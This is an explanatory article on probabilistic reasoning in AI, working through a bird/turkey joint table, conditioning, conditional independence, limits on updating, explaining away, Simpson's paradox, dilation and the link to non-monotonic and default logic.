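# Why one new fact can change every probability, and how models avoid specifying a full joint distribution

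## What does a probability model contain, and what does it mean to add a fact to it?

Probability theory assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to uncertain statements and gives rules for revising them as information comes in. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to build programs that must act on incomplete information, such as one that diagnoses a patient from a few symptoms. In the 1970s and 1980s, many of them thought it impractical because a single new fact can change every probability in a model, and because a model that covers every combination of facts needs twice as many numbers for each additional fact it covers. Both features follow from the basic definitions, as a model of one unknown animal can show.

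### The joint table

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. Take three propositions about an animal that nobody has yet seen: it is a bird, it is a turkey, it flies. Each may be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in the section *9.1 Probability* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, start from "possible worlds", each of them one way things could be, and a combination of this kind picks out such a world by settling every proposition in the model. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination, and the probabilities sum to 1. A joint table is a joint distribution in full, with one entry per combination. Here is one for the animal, with figures invented for the purpose:

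| Bird | Turkey | Flies | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.0005 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.0095 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.1795 |
| yes | no | no | 0.0105 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0.08 |
| no | no | no | 0.72 |

The two zeros are there because every turkey is a bird.

The probability of a proposition is the sum of the entries in the rows where it is true. The animal flies in three rows with nonzero entries, so P(flies) = 0.0005 + 0.1795 + 0.08 = 0.26. Similarly, P(bird) = 0.2 and P(turkey) = 0.01. The textbook treats such a number as a measure of belief. On that reading, the animal either flies or it doesn't, and 0.26 reflects uncertainty about which is true, not the degree to which it flies.

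Those three numbers cannot replace the table, because the probability of two things together is not a function of their separate probabilities. An earlier edition of the textbook, in *8.1.3 Conditional Probability*, illustrates this with one toss of a fair coin. "Heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5, yet "heads and tails" is impossible, while "heads and heads" has probability 0.5 because it is the same as "heads". In the animal example, if being a bird did not change the probability of flying, the probability of both would be 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052. The table gives 0.18, and only its joint entries contain this connection between the two propositions.

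### Conditioning

Suppose a reliable witness reports that the animal is a bird. This rules out the four rows in which "bird" is false. The other four sum to only 0.2, so we divide each by 0.2 to make them sum to 1 again. They become 0.0025, 0.0475, 0.8975 and 0.0525. The animal flies in the rows with 0.0025 and 0.8975, so the probability that it flies is now 0.9.

This operation is conditioning: discard the combinations that conflict with what has come to light, and rescale the rest. The result is a conditional probability. P(flies | bird) reads "the probability that it flies, given that it is a bird", and the general formula is

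P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e),

where e is the evidence, meaning the set of facts on which one conditions. For the bird, that is 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9. The formula needs P(e) to be greater than zero. In this model nobody can condition on the animal being a turkey but not a bird, since those rows hold nothing to rescale.

Now the witness looks again and reports a turkey. This rules out two more rows. The remaining two sum to 0.05, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.05 for flying and 0.95 for not flying. Conditioning the original table directly on "turkey" gives the same result, 0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.05. The probability of flying has gone from 0.26 to 0.9 to 0.05 without any change to the model. The 0.9 was correct when we knew only that the animal was a bird.

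The first report, that the animal is a bird, also raised the probability of a turkey from 0.01 to 0.05, because turkeys make up a larger share of birds than of animals in general. If the witness had reported instead that the animal flies, the probability of a bird would have risen from 0.2 to about 0.69, and that of a turkey would have fallen from 0.01 to about 0.002. Conditioning applies to the whole table, so a fact about one proposition can change the probabilities of all the others.

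One rule for conditioning is that the evidence must include everything observed about the case, as Poole and Mackworth insist. Someone who knows that the animal is a turkey but conditions only on its being a bird will do the arithmetic correctly and get 0.9, which is badly wrong given what they know.

The other rule is to enter a discovered fact by conditioning on it, rather than by adding a statement such as P(turkey) = 1 to the model. That statement means that the animal is a turkey in every possible world, whereas the witness has established only that the worlds of interest are those in which it is one. The earlier edition gives a parallel example with an emu. Its model gives birds a 0.8 probability of flying and emus a 0.001 probability, and makes it certain that emus are birds. No probability distribution satisfies these three statements together with P(emu) = 1, because if every animal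 were an emu, every bird would be an emu, and the probability of flying would have to be both 0.8 and 0.001. Conditioning avoids this contradiction because it leaves the original distribution unchanged.

A modeller can choose which known facts to build into the model and which to treat as evidence. If she knows from the start that the animal is a bird, she can skip the eight-row table and write down the four rescaled rows directly. Every later answer will be the same, and this takes less work because the model doesn't have to cover other animals. In either case, the model has to be reasonable at its chosen starting point, and she has to condition on everything she learns after that.

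P(flies | bird) is different from the probability that the sentence "if it is a bird, then it flies" is true in classical logic. There, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so every animal that isn't a bird makes this one true. In the table, only flightless birds make it false, so its probability is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Similarly, "if it is a bird, then it does not fly" has probability 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. Both probabilities are high mostly because most of the animals are not birds. The conditional probability is the useful quantity because it is calculated only over birds.

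### What an added premise does in classical logic

In classical logic, the standard system of deductive reasoning, a conclusion follows from premises if it is true whenever they all are. Classical logic can be seen as the limiting case of the scheme above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that the truth values "true" and "false" correspond to the probabilities 1 and 0, and that if all the premises of a valid argument have probability 1, so does the conclusion.

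Away from that limit, the two differ. As Adnan Darwiche explains in *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a reasoner has deduced that a bird flies, learning that its wing is broken cannot undo the deduction.

A conclusion follows from some premises when it holds in every possible row of the table where the premises hold. Adding a premise can only remove rows, so the conclusion still holds in all the rows that remain. For example, "it is a bird" follows from "it is a turkey", and learning the animal's colour, age or habits cannot overturn it. A probability strictly between 0 and 1, however, can rise or fall when rows are removed, because it is a share of the total probability in the remaining rows.

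In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, even when the new premises contradict it. Suppose the premises are "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", and someone adds that Tweety is a turkey and that no turkey flies. We can still conclude that Tweety flies, but we can now also conclude that Tweety does not. The premises have become inconsistent, and classical logic allows anything to be derived from inconsistent premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) notes. That entry treats withdrawing "Tweety flies" on learning that Tweety is a penguin or a kiwi as ordinary good reasoning that monotonic logics cannot express.

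### The chain rule and conditional independence

Rearranging the formula for conditional probability gives P(a and b) = P(a) × P(b | a). Apply it repeatedly and the result is the chain rule, which turns any entry of a joint table into a product:

P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

The second row of the animal table, the flightless turkey, has probability P(bird) × P(turkey | bird) × P(does not fly | bird, turkey) = 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0095. The chain rule holds for every distribution and any order of the propositions, but by itself it doesn't reduce how many numbers we must specify, because each factor is conditioned on all the propositions before it. In general, three propositions require one number for the first, two for the second (one for each truth value of the first) and four for the third. The total is seven, the same as for an eight-row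 table, where the last entry is fixed because the rows must sum to 1.

Savings come only from an additional claim, that some of what came before makes no difference. Two propositions a and b are conditionally independent given c when

P(a | b, c) = P(a | c),

so that for someone who already knows c, learning b does not change the probability of a. The full definition asks for this whichever truth values b and c turn out to have. The relation is symmetric: if b is idle for a, then a is idle for b. An equivalent statement is that, given c, the probability of a and b together is the product of their separate probabilities.

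Kathryn Laskey (1990), in *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment*, a paper that proposed a program for building and revising probability models, has an example that fits the animal. Learning that a turkey is brown, one may judge, does not change the probability that it flies:

P(flies | bird, turkey, brown) = P(flies | bird, turkey).

Adding "brown" to the table as a fourth proposition splits every row in two. If 80 per cent of turkeys are brown, whether or not they fly, the 0.0005 probability for flying turkeys splits into 0.0004 brown and 0.0001 not brown, and the 0.0095 for flightless turkeys splits into 0.0076 and 0.0019. The share of brown turkeys that fly is 0.0004 / 0.008, which is still 0.05.

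The phrase "given c" is essential. Poole and Mackworth's *9.2 Independence* gives the example of a student's exam, where the grade depends on the answers and the answers depend partly on the student's intelligence. Intelligence is relevant to predicting the grade if you haven't seen the answers, because it affects what they are likely to be, but an examiner who has the answers can ignore it. The reverse also happens, when two unrelated causes become related once somebody observes their common effect, a pattern known as explaining away. Some pairs stay dependent. In the animal table, turkey and flying are not conditionally independent given bird, since the probability of flying is 0.05 for turkeys and about 0.94 for the other birds.

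### Two difficulties

The fall from 0.9 to 0.05 in the example reproduces Laskey's figures for Tweety. She drew the general lesson that the probability of b given a need not be related to the probability of b given a and c, so whenever a new fact arrives, "all our probability assignments are potentially up for grabs". A complete model is also large, because n propositions need about 2ⁿ numbers, one for each combination of truth values. She wrote that this "bleak picture" had contributed to a belief that probability was impractical for computing with uncertainty.

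Laskey called the dependence of probabilities on context the theory's main difficulty and also the source of its strength. The table supports her view, since it gives the right answers for both birds and turkeys without contradiction. Her account of exceptions helps explain why. When a rule holds with probability p, the remainder, 1 − p, summarizes all the exceptions that nobody has listed. In the animal example, the 0.1 of birds that do not fly is such a summary. Adding "turkey" to the model gives turkeys their own rows and splits the 0.1 into 0.0475 for turkeys and 0.0525 for all other birds that do not fly, including penguins and birds with broken wings.

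Both difficulties arise because a model can account for a new fact only if it already contains, in some form, the probabilities that involve that fact. If the modeller had left out "turkey" to save space, the table would have four rows: 0.18 for birds that fly, 0.02 for birds that do not, 0.08 for non-birds that fly, and 0.72 for non-birds that do not. These numbers are all correct, and P(flies | bird) is still 0.9, but no calculation on them will produce the 0.05 needed when the witness reports a turkey. If any proposition might matter to any other, the modeller cannot leave any out, and each one included doubles the table, from four rows to eight with "turkey" and to sixteen with "brown".

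Storing the effect of each fact separately is not enough either. P(flies | turkey) and P(flies | brown) do not determine P(flies | turkey, brown), because facts may matter in combination in ways that they do not matter alone. The number of probabilities needed therefore grows with the number of combinations of facts, not just the number of facts. *8.2 Independence*, in the earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives this number as 2ⁿ − 1 for n two-valued variables and says that finding even one probability may require starting from "an enormous database of probabilities".

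Judging one fact irrelevant to another reduces both the number of probabilities that change and the number that must be specified. If colour makes no difference to whether a turkey flies, then learning the colour leaves the probability of flight at 0.05, and nobody has to supply separate figures for brown and white turkeys. Laskey called conditional independence, which statisticians had been applying for years, the primary tool for making probability practical. Bayesian networks, which she described as a more recent innovation, record judgements of independence as a graph.

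## How far can one new fact move a probability?

Learning that a bird was a turkey lowered the probability that it flies from 0.9 to 0.05. The probability that a bird flies and the probability that a bird is a turkey determine whether a drop that large is possible.

### The limits

Let a be what the reasoner already knows (the animal is a bird), b the proposition of interest (it flies) and c the new fact (it is a turkey). Write p for P(b | a) and q for P(c | a). By the definition of conditional probability,

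P(b | a, c) = P(b and c | a) / q.

The only unknown on the right is the overlap, the share of birds that both fly and are turkeys. It cannot exceed p or q, because it is part of both groups. It also cannot fall below p + q − 1. If 90 birds in 100 fly and 50 in 100 are female, the two groups add up to 140, so at least 40 birds must belong to both. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, give these limits on a conjunction for any two events whose separate probabilities are known. Dividing by q turns them into limits on the revised probability:

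max(0, (p + q − 1)/q) ≤ P(b | a, c) ≤ min(1, p/q).

Gilio's *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* gives the same interval and also shows that it is exact. Every value in the interval, including the endpoints, is consistent with the given p and q, so narrowing it requires further information.

For the turkey, p = 0.9 and q = 0.05. The lower limit is 0, since p + q is less than 1, and the upper limit is 1, since p/q is 18. All the turkeys could be among the 10 per cent of birds that do not fly, or all could be among the 90 per cent that do, so p and q alone do not limit the revised probability. For a fact true of half of all birds, such as being female, q is 0.5 and the range is from (0.9 + 0.5 − 1)/0.5 = 0.8 to 1. Of 100 birds, 50 are female and 10 are flightless, so even if all 10 flightless birds were female, 40 of the 50 females would fly.

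With p fixed at 0.9, the range narrows as the new fact becomes less surprising:

| Probability of the new fact (q) | Lowest possible P(b given a and c) | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.889 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.899 | 0.909 |

In general, a new fact with probability q can move a claim's probability p to anywhere from 0 to 1 when q is no larger than either p or 1 − p. If p is 1, the lower and upper limits on the new probability are both 1, so no fact with a positive probability can change it, as in classical logic. Any smaller p can fall to 0, and even when p is 0.999, a fact with a probability of one in a thousand can be enough.

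Within these limits, the likelihood ratio determines where the probability of b lands after conditioning on c. This ratio is the probability of c when b is true divided by the probability of c when b is false. Conditioning on c multiplies the odds of b by this ratio, where the odds are the probability of b divided by the probability of its negation. In the joint table of the previous section, turkeys make up 47.5 per cent of flightless birds but only about 0.28 per cent of flying ones, so the ratio is about 1/171. Learning that a bird is a turkey therefore lowers the odds that it flies from 9 (a probability of 0.9) to about 0.053 (a probability of 0.05).

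Reasoning from the special case to the general one also gives limits. Suppose someone knows that turkeys fly with probability 0.05 and that 5 per cent of birds are turkeys, and wants the probability that a bird flies. The turkeys contribute 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the other 95 per cent of birds could contribute anything from 0 to 0.95. Gilio's formula for this case therefore puts the answer between 0.0025 and 0.9525. The probability for turkeys constrains the probability for birds very little, though slightly more than the reverse.

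Gilio also covers the case where the modeller knows only minimum values for p and q. The lower limit rises with both, so putting the minimums into the formula gives a valid lower limit. If b and c each hold in at least 90 per cent of cases, then b has a probability of at least 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889, once c is known.

### Possible revisions average to the starting value

A second constraint concerns all the possible findings together. Before looking, the reasoner knows that c will turn out either true or false, and

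P(b) = P(b | c) × P(c) + P(b | not c) × P(not c).

The current probability is the average of the values it might soon take, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes this as a theorem of probability theory. For birds in the table, the probability of flight is 0.05 for turkeys and 0.1795/0.19, or about 0.945, for the rest. Turkeys are 5% of the birds, so the weighted average is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.945, or about 0.9.

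Gong and Meng (2017) point out in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that a fact raises a probability exactly when its negation would lower it. The two changes are also equal in size once each is multiplied by the chance of learning that fact. For example, learning that a bird is a turkey lowers the probability that it flies by 0.85 and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, while learning that it is not a turkey raises the probability by about 0.045 and has a 95 per cent chance, so both products are 0.0425. A doctor therefore makes a mistake if she expects a test to raise her confidence in a diagnosis whatever the result, because she should already have the higher confidence.

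The averaging rule also limits how often large changes occur. If b now has probability p, the chance of learning something that lowers it to r or below is at most (1 − p)/(1 − r). For example, a drop from 0.9 to 0.05 or below can happen at most 0.1/0.95 of the time, or about 10.5 per cent. A reasoner whose probabilities match the frequencies of events will therefore seldom learn a fact that completely reverses a probability, even if any of a thousand rare facts could do so.

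### Explaining away

The limits and the averaging rule hold for any pair of propositions. The patterns that follow involve three or more, and in each, the effect of one fact depends on which others the reasoner already knows.

A standard textbook example, simplified here to three variables, is a house with a burglar alarm. On a given day, a burglary has probability 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002, and neither affects the other. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 if only the burglary does, 0.29 if only the earthquake does, and 0.001 if neither does.

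Suppose the owner hears the alarm. The probability of a burglary together with an alarm is 0.001 × (0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.94), or about 0.00094. The probability of an alarm without a burglary is 0.999 × (0.002 × 0.29 + 0.998 × 0.001), or about 0.00158. The probability of a burglary is now 0.00094/(0.00094 + 0.00158), or about 0.374. An earthquake, at 0.231, and false alarms account for most of the rest.

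Then the radio reports an earthquake. Among days with both an earthquake and an alarm, the share with a burglary is

0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.29) ≈ 0.003.

The earthquake report lowers the probability of a burglary from 0.374 to 0.003, a factor of more than a hundred, even though earthquakes don't prevent burglaries. If the owner had learned instead that there was no earthquake, the probability would have risen to about 0.485. The average of 0.003 and 0.485, weighted by how likely each case was before the report, is again 0.374.

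This effect is called explaining away. Before the alarm, news of an earthquake would have left the probability of burglary at 0.001, because the two were independent. After the alarm, the same news makes burglary less likely, because an earthquake could account for the alarm. The probability of burglary falls only to about three times its original value, because an alarm is about three times as likely with both causes present as with an earthquake alone.

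Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, illustrates the same pattern with a doctoral student whose experiments go badly. Either the theory is wrong or the program has a bug, and finding the bug makes the student somewhat less worried about the theory.

### Facts that matter only together

A fact that doesn't change a probability by itself can also settle the question when combined with another fact. If two fair coins are tossed, the probability that they land on different sides (the exclusive-or of the two results) is 1/2. After someone sees that the first coin shows heads, the probability is still 1/2, because the second coin is as likely to show heads as tails. Seeing only the second coin doesn't change it either, but someone who has seen both coins knows the answer.

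Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, describe a person who gives each of two coins probability 1/2 of landing heads and then learns whether the coins match. Each probability stays at 1/2, but once the person knows that the coins match, the result of one determines the other. Any two of the three propositions (the first coin landed heads, the second landed heads, and they match) are independent, and any two together determine the third.

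The example extends to any number of coins. If twenty coins are tossed, learning any nineteen of the results leaves the probability of an odd number of heads at 1/2, and learning the last one moves it to 0 or 1. A modeller who tests the results one at a time, or in groups of up to nineteen, will conclude that none of them matters. This is the extreme case of the earlier point that the effects of separate facts do not determine their joint effect.

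### Reversal

A further fact can turn evidence in favour of something into evidence against it. Charig and colleagues (1986) compared treatments for kidney stones, among them open surgery and a keyhole operation that removes the stone through a small puncture in the back. These are the success rates for the two, with the stones divided by size:

| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
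| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on small stones and on large stones, but worse overall. For a patient chosen at random from the 700, the probability of success is 80 per cent, and learning that the patient had open surgery lowers it to 78 per cent. If the stone is known to have been small, the same fact raises the probability from 88 to 93 per cent. If the stone is known to have been large, it raises the probability from 72 to 73 per cent.

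This is Simpson's paradox. Each treatment's overall success rate is an average of its rates for small and large stones, weighted by the share of each size it was used on. Large stones are harder to treat, and they made up three quarters of the open operations but less than a quarter of the keyhole ones. If both treatments had been used on the mix of stones found in all 700 patients, with the same success rates for each size, the overall rates would have been about 83 per cent for open surgery and 78 per cent for keyhole.

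Gong and Meng discuss the general form of Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment is better in each of K groups of patients but worse overall. They prove that the paradox is equivalent to pooling the groups by rules that lead to "sure loss", meaning that a probability moves in the same direction whatever one observes. The averaging rule makes this impossible under any single distribution.

All the figures in the table are correct. The 78 per cent is the right prediction for a patient about whom the records show only that she had open surgery. It is a poor guide to which operation to choose, because it partly reflects which patients received each operation. A modeller also cannot record "open surgery counts against success" as a fixed property of the evidence, because even the direction of the effect depends on what else is known.

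### One fact that moves everything

In the patterns so far, a new fact changed one probability, but a single fact can also change every probability in a model. Suppose a building has 100 lamps on one circuit, and the power fails with probability 0.01. When the power is on, each lamp is lit with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and when it is off, none are lit. Each lamp is therefore lit with probability 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97.

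If a caretaker learns that the power is off, the probability that each of the 100 lamps is lit falls from 0.97 to 0. If he instead sees one dark lamp, the probability of a power failure rises from 0.01 to about 0.34, and the probability that any other lamp is lit falls to 0.65. A second dark lamp raises the probability of a power failure to 0.96 and lowers the probability that each of the remaining 98 lamps is lit to about 0.04. If he then sees a lit lamp, he knows that the power is on, and the probability that each lamp he has not yet seen is lit rises to 0.98.

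The lamp example supports Laskey's point about new facts and shows that it is separate from her worry about the size of the model. A joint table for the model's 101 propositions would have 2¹⁰¹ rows. Three numbers (0.01, 0.98 and 0) specify the model completely, yet one observation can change every one of its answers.

### Total evidence

If the next fact can reverse a conclusion, it matters which facts the reasoner conditions on. The requirement of total evidence is the rule that the evidence must include everything observed. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, attributes it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, among others, and describes the puzzle it is meant to solve. Jones is between fifty and sixty, and people of that age live at least fifteen more years with probability r. Jones is also between fifty-five and sixty-five, and for that group the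 probability is s, which is lower. Both premises are true, yet they appear to give Jones two different probabilities. Carnap's answer is that neither inference is legitimate, because neither uses everything we know, which is that Jones is between fifty-five and sixty.

Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford, was suspicious of the requirement to use all of one's evidence, for two reasons. First, people constantly estimate probabilities, as when they forecast the weather or catch a ball, without listing their evidence, and statisticians often leave out part of their data because using all of it is too cumbersome. Second, deductive logic has no such requirement. A valid argument from two beliefs stays valid whatever else a person believes, so the requirement would be a new principle needed only for uncertain reasoning.

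Suppes argues that the puzzle mixes up two distributions. The statement that people between fifty and sixty live fifteen more years with probability r belongs to the distribution held before learning Jones's age. The conclusion about Jones belongs to a new distribution, obtained by conditioning on his age. Conditioning on "fifty to sixty" and conditioning on "fifty-five to sixty-five" give different distributions, which can disagree without contradiction. Suppes proves that if a single distribution gave both age ranges probability 1, r and s would have to be equal. A person whose current beliefs form one coherent distribution has therefore already taken account of all the evidence she thinks relevant and needs no extra rule.

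That removes the paradox but leaves a practical problem, as Suppes acknowledged. Someone still has to decide which of the countless things happening around a person count as evidence. He called the idea that conditioning alone could do this "a piece of pure fantasy". The limits derived above partly answer the question. If q, the probability of the omitted fact given the evidence already used, is close to 1, leaving the fact out does little harm. A surprising fact may change other probabilities greatly, but you can't tell from its probability alone whether it does.

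Good's total evidence theorem, as Grünwald and Halpern (2014) call it in *When Ignorance is Bliss* after the statistician I. J. Good, also supports using all the evidence. It says that a person with a single distribution who learns something at no cost can expect to decide at least as well as before. Suppose someone must guess whether a bird flies. Knowing only that it is a bird, she guesses yes and is right 90 per cent of the time. If she will also learn whether it is a turkey, she can guess no for turkeys and yes for other birds. She is then right with probability 0.0475 (turkeys that don't fly) + 0.8975 (other birds that do) = 0.945. Learning the bird's colour might not help her, but it could not hurt her, because she could still make the same guess.

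Even a person who uses every fact can go wrong by misdescribing what she learned, as in the three prisoners puzzle, one of the examples in Gong and Meng. One of three condemned men, A, B and C, has been chosen at random for parole. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If A conditions only on the fact that B will be executed, he and C each have a 1/2 chance of parole. But A should condition on the guard naming B, because that is what he learned. If C has the parole, the guard must name B. If A has it, the guard can name either man, and names B with some probability g. A's chance of parole is then g/(1 + g), which is 1/3 if the guard picks evenly, 1/2 if he always names B when he can, and 0 if he names B only when he must.

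Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, a reply to Gong and Meng, argues that conditioning on a fact is legitimate only under a protocol, a prior specification of what one might learn and when. Three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order have 8 possible histories and 256 possible sets of histories, but only 15 of those sets correspond to a stage the observer could reach. Conditioning on any other set does not describe anything she could have learned. Bayesians commonly reply that one should condition on everything, including the fact that one learned it. Shafer answers that this requires a probability model of the whole process of learning, which often nobody can supply. His objection seems to me to weaken the claim that conditioning is a complete method, but it does not affect the arithmetic where the protocol is clear, as it is with most tests and measurements.

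### When the model is a set of distributions

A modeller who does not know the joint distribution may work with the set of all distributions consistent with what she does know. A proposition then has a range of probabilities, from the lowest in the set to the highest. The usual way to update on a new fact is to condition every distribution in the set on it. The limits at the start of this section are ranges of this kind, for someone who knows p and q but nothing about the overlap.

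A model that uses a set of probability distributions can become less precise when it learns a new fact. Suppose you toss a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads with unknown probability x, between 0 and 1. The probability that they match is ½x + ½(1 − x) = 1/2 for every x, so all the distributions in the set agree. If you then see that the fair coin landed heads, the coins match only if the second also landed heads, so the probability of a match becomes x, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If you see tails, it becomes 1 − x, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, which presents this example, calls this loss of precision unintuitive.

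This widening of the range whichever result comes in is called dilation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman made the first systematic study of it in 1993, according to Pedersen and Wheeler. It also occurs when someone knows that 90 per cent of birds fly and 5 per cent are turkeys, but not how many turkeys fly. Her probability that a given bird flies starts at exactly 0.9. It widens to the range from 0 to 1 if she learns that the bird is a turkey, and to the range from about 0.895 to 0.947 if she learns that it is not.

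The philosopher Roger White used a version of the coin example in 2010 to argue against using sets of distributions at all. In it, learning that the coins match changes the probability of heads on the fair coin from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. White argued that if you know your probability will be the whole range tomorrow whatever you learn, it should be the whole range today, which is absurd for a coin you know to be fair.

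The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each member of the set obeys the averaging rule. In the first coin example, the member with x = 0.9 goes to 0.9 on heads and 0.1 on tails, which average to 1/2. Heads and tails lead to the same range but to different sets of distributions, because a member at the top of the range after one result is at the bottom after the other. The range alone therefore doesn't fully describe the state of belief. I find this convincing as a defence of consistency, but it doesn't settle what to do in practice with a range from 0 to 1.

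Pedersen and Wheeler find that dilation requires members of the set to differ in the direction of the dependence. The observation lowers the proposition's probability under members near the bottom of the widened range and raises it under members near the top. In the first coin example, these are the members with x below 1/2 and those with x above 1/2. Dilation cannot happen if the modeller knows that the two events are independent, because they are then independent under every member of the set. Eva and Stern show that giving up numerical probabilities does not avoid the problem, because similar losses of opinion follow from weak rules for judgements of the form "I am at least as confident in this as in that".

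Gong and Meng compare the usual way of updating a set of probabilities, which is to condition every member, with two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule. The same observation can widen a range under one alternative and narrow it under the other, and Gong and Meng conclude that choosing a rule takes judgement. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation under ordinary conditioning as one reason to explore rules that narrow the range instead.

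Dilation can make it better to ignore a fact, which Good's theorem rules out only for a single distribution. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of a doctor deciding between flu and tuberculosis who learns the patient's address. She knows how common each disease is, but not how either varies by neighbourhood. Suppose tuberculosis has probability 1/3. If she ignores the address and diagnoses flu, she is wrong a third of the time, whatever the true relation between address and disease. If she instead conditions every distribution consistent with what she knows, the probability of tuberculosis dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1. She then chooses between the diagnoses at random to guard against the worst case, and is wrong half the time.

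A uniform prior over the unknown relation gives the doctor a single distribution again, but it does not always help. Suppose the city has two neighbourhoods and tuberculosis has probability 0.45. One earlier patient from the same neighbourhood who had tuberculosis raises the new patient's probability to 4 × 0.45 / (0.45 + 3), about 0.52, which reverses the diagnosis. Grünwald and Halpern show that with small samples, convenient priors like this one can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the address. With enough past cases, any reasonable prior brings the doctor close to the true relation, and using the address then improves her diagnoses.

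## Is this the same as non-monotonic reasoning in logic?

When we learn that a bird is a turkey, the probability that it flies falls from 0.9 to 0.05. This resembles the withdrawal of "Tweety flies" in non-monotonic logic, but only partly, because we can add two kinds of information to a probability model. One is a fact about the case at hand, such as "this bird is a turkey". Conditioning on it can raise or lower any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so degrees of belief change non-monotonically. The other is a statement about the distribution itself, such as "turkeys fly with probability 0.05". Adding such a statement never cancels anything that followed from the earlier ones. Nguyen notes in *On Non-Monotonic Conditional Reasoning* that the logic of probability statements is monotonic, although P(a | e) can rise or fall as the evidence e grows.

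### Adding constraints to a list

Benjamin Grosof's 1986 paper *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning* illustrates the second kind of addition with a man named Igor. Igor has more than three drinks with probability 0.3, and when he does, he gets into a bar fight with probability 0.6. The probability of a fight is therefore at least 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. It could be as high as 0.88, because the list does not include the probability that Igor fights when he drinks less. If that probability is added as 0.2, the probability of a fight becomes exactly 0.18 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the earlier conclusion that it is at least 0.18 is still true.

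Each new constraint can only rule out distributions, so a limit that held for all of them still holds for those that remain. Classical logic is monotonic for the same reason.

People usually conclude more than the axioms of probability imply. In Grosof's second example, 10 per cent of the cars made by an imaginary company, Neptune, break down in their first 1,000 miles. The axioms allow any breakdown probability for a Triton, one of Neptune's models, but most people would say 0.1, because nothing suggests that Tritons differ from other Neptunes. If they then learn that the figure for Tritons is 0.05, they drop the 0.1. This reasoning is non-monotonic in the logician's sense, since a new statement has removed a conclusion. People reached that conclusion by presuming that the model of car was irrelevant, which the axioms don't require.

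The next example is a Triton station wagon. If we assume it is like other Neptunes, the probability is 0.1, and if we assume it is like other Tritons, it is 0.05. Grosof observes that people prefer the probability for the most specific class that has one, here 0.05, and keep using it if they learn that the car is also blue and air-conditioned. He restates this practice as a rule to assume as much conditional independence as the known probabilities allow and, where two assumptions conflict, to keep the one about the narrower class.

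This rule gives an answer when the classes are nested, as with station-wagon Tritons, Tritons and Neptunes. If the known figures are for Tritons and for blue Neptunes, neither class contains the other, so a blue Triton has no single most specific class. Grosof left open which independences a reasoner should presume, but reported early signs that presuming them indiscriminately is often undesirable.

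### Default logic

Logicians had already built systems for withdrawing conclusions without using probabilities. The best known is default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980. It extends ordinary logic with default rules such as "birds fly", which have unlisted exceptions. In its simplest form, a default lets you conclude b once you have concluded a, provided b is consistent with everything else you have concluded. Applying the defaults until none adds anything new produces a set of conclusions called an extension.

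A reasoner told only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. If the reasoner is also told that Tweety is a turkey and that no turkey flies, "Tweety flies" is inconsistent with the premises, so the default does not apply. The reasoner then no longer draws the conclusion, and no contradiction arises.

If "turkeys don't fly" is also a default, whichever rule the reasoner applies first blocks the other, so there are two extensions, and Tweety flies in only one of them. Reiter's logic gives no priority to the rule about the narrower class. *On Specificity in Default Logic* fixes this by computing priorities among the defaults. Reiter's logic does handle irrelevant facts well. If Tweety is a brown bird, flying is consistent with everything known, so the default still applies.

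In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor point to a different problem. "If it is a turkey, it normally flies" differs from "normally, it is either not a turkey or it flies", just as a conditional probability differs from the probability of an "if … then" sentence. But once the reasoner knows that the bird is a turkey, the natural translations of the two sentences into default logic act identically.

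### Reading "birds fly" as a probability close to 1

The philosopher Ernest Adams developed a probabilistic reading of such rules, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl brought it into artificial intelligence in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. On this reading, "birds fly" means that P(flies | bird) is at least 1 − ε for a small positive number ε. A set of rules entails another rule if the conclusion's probability can be brought as close to 1 as desired by making the premises' probabilities close enough to 1.

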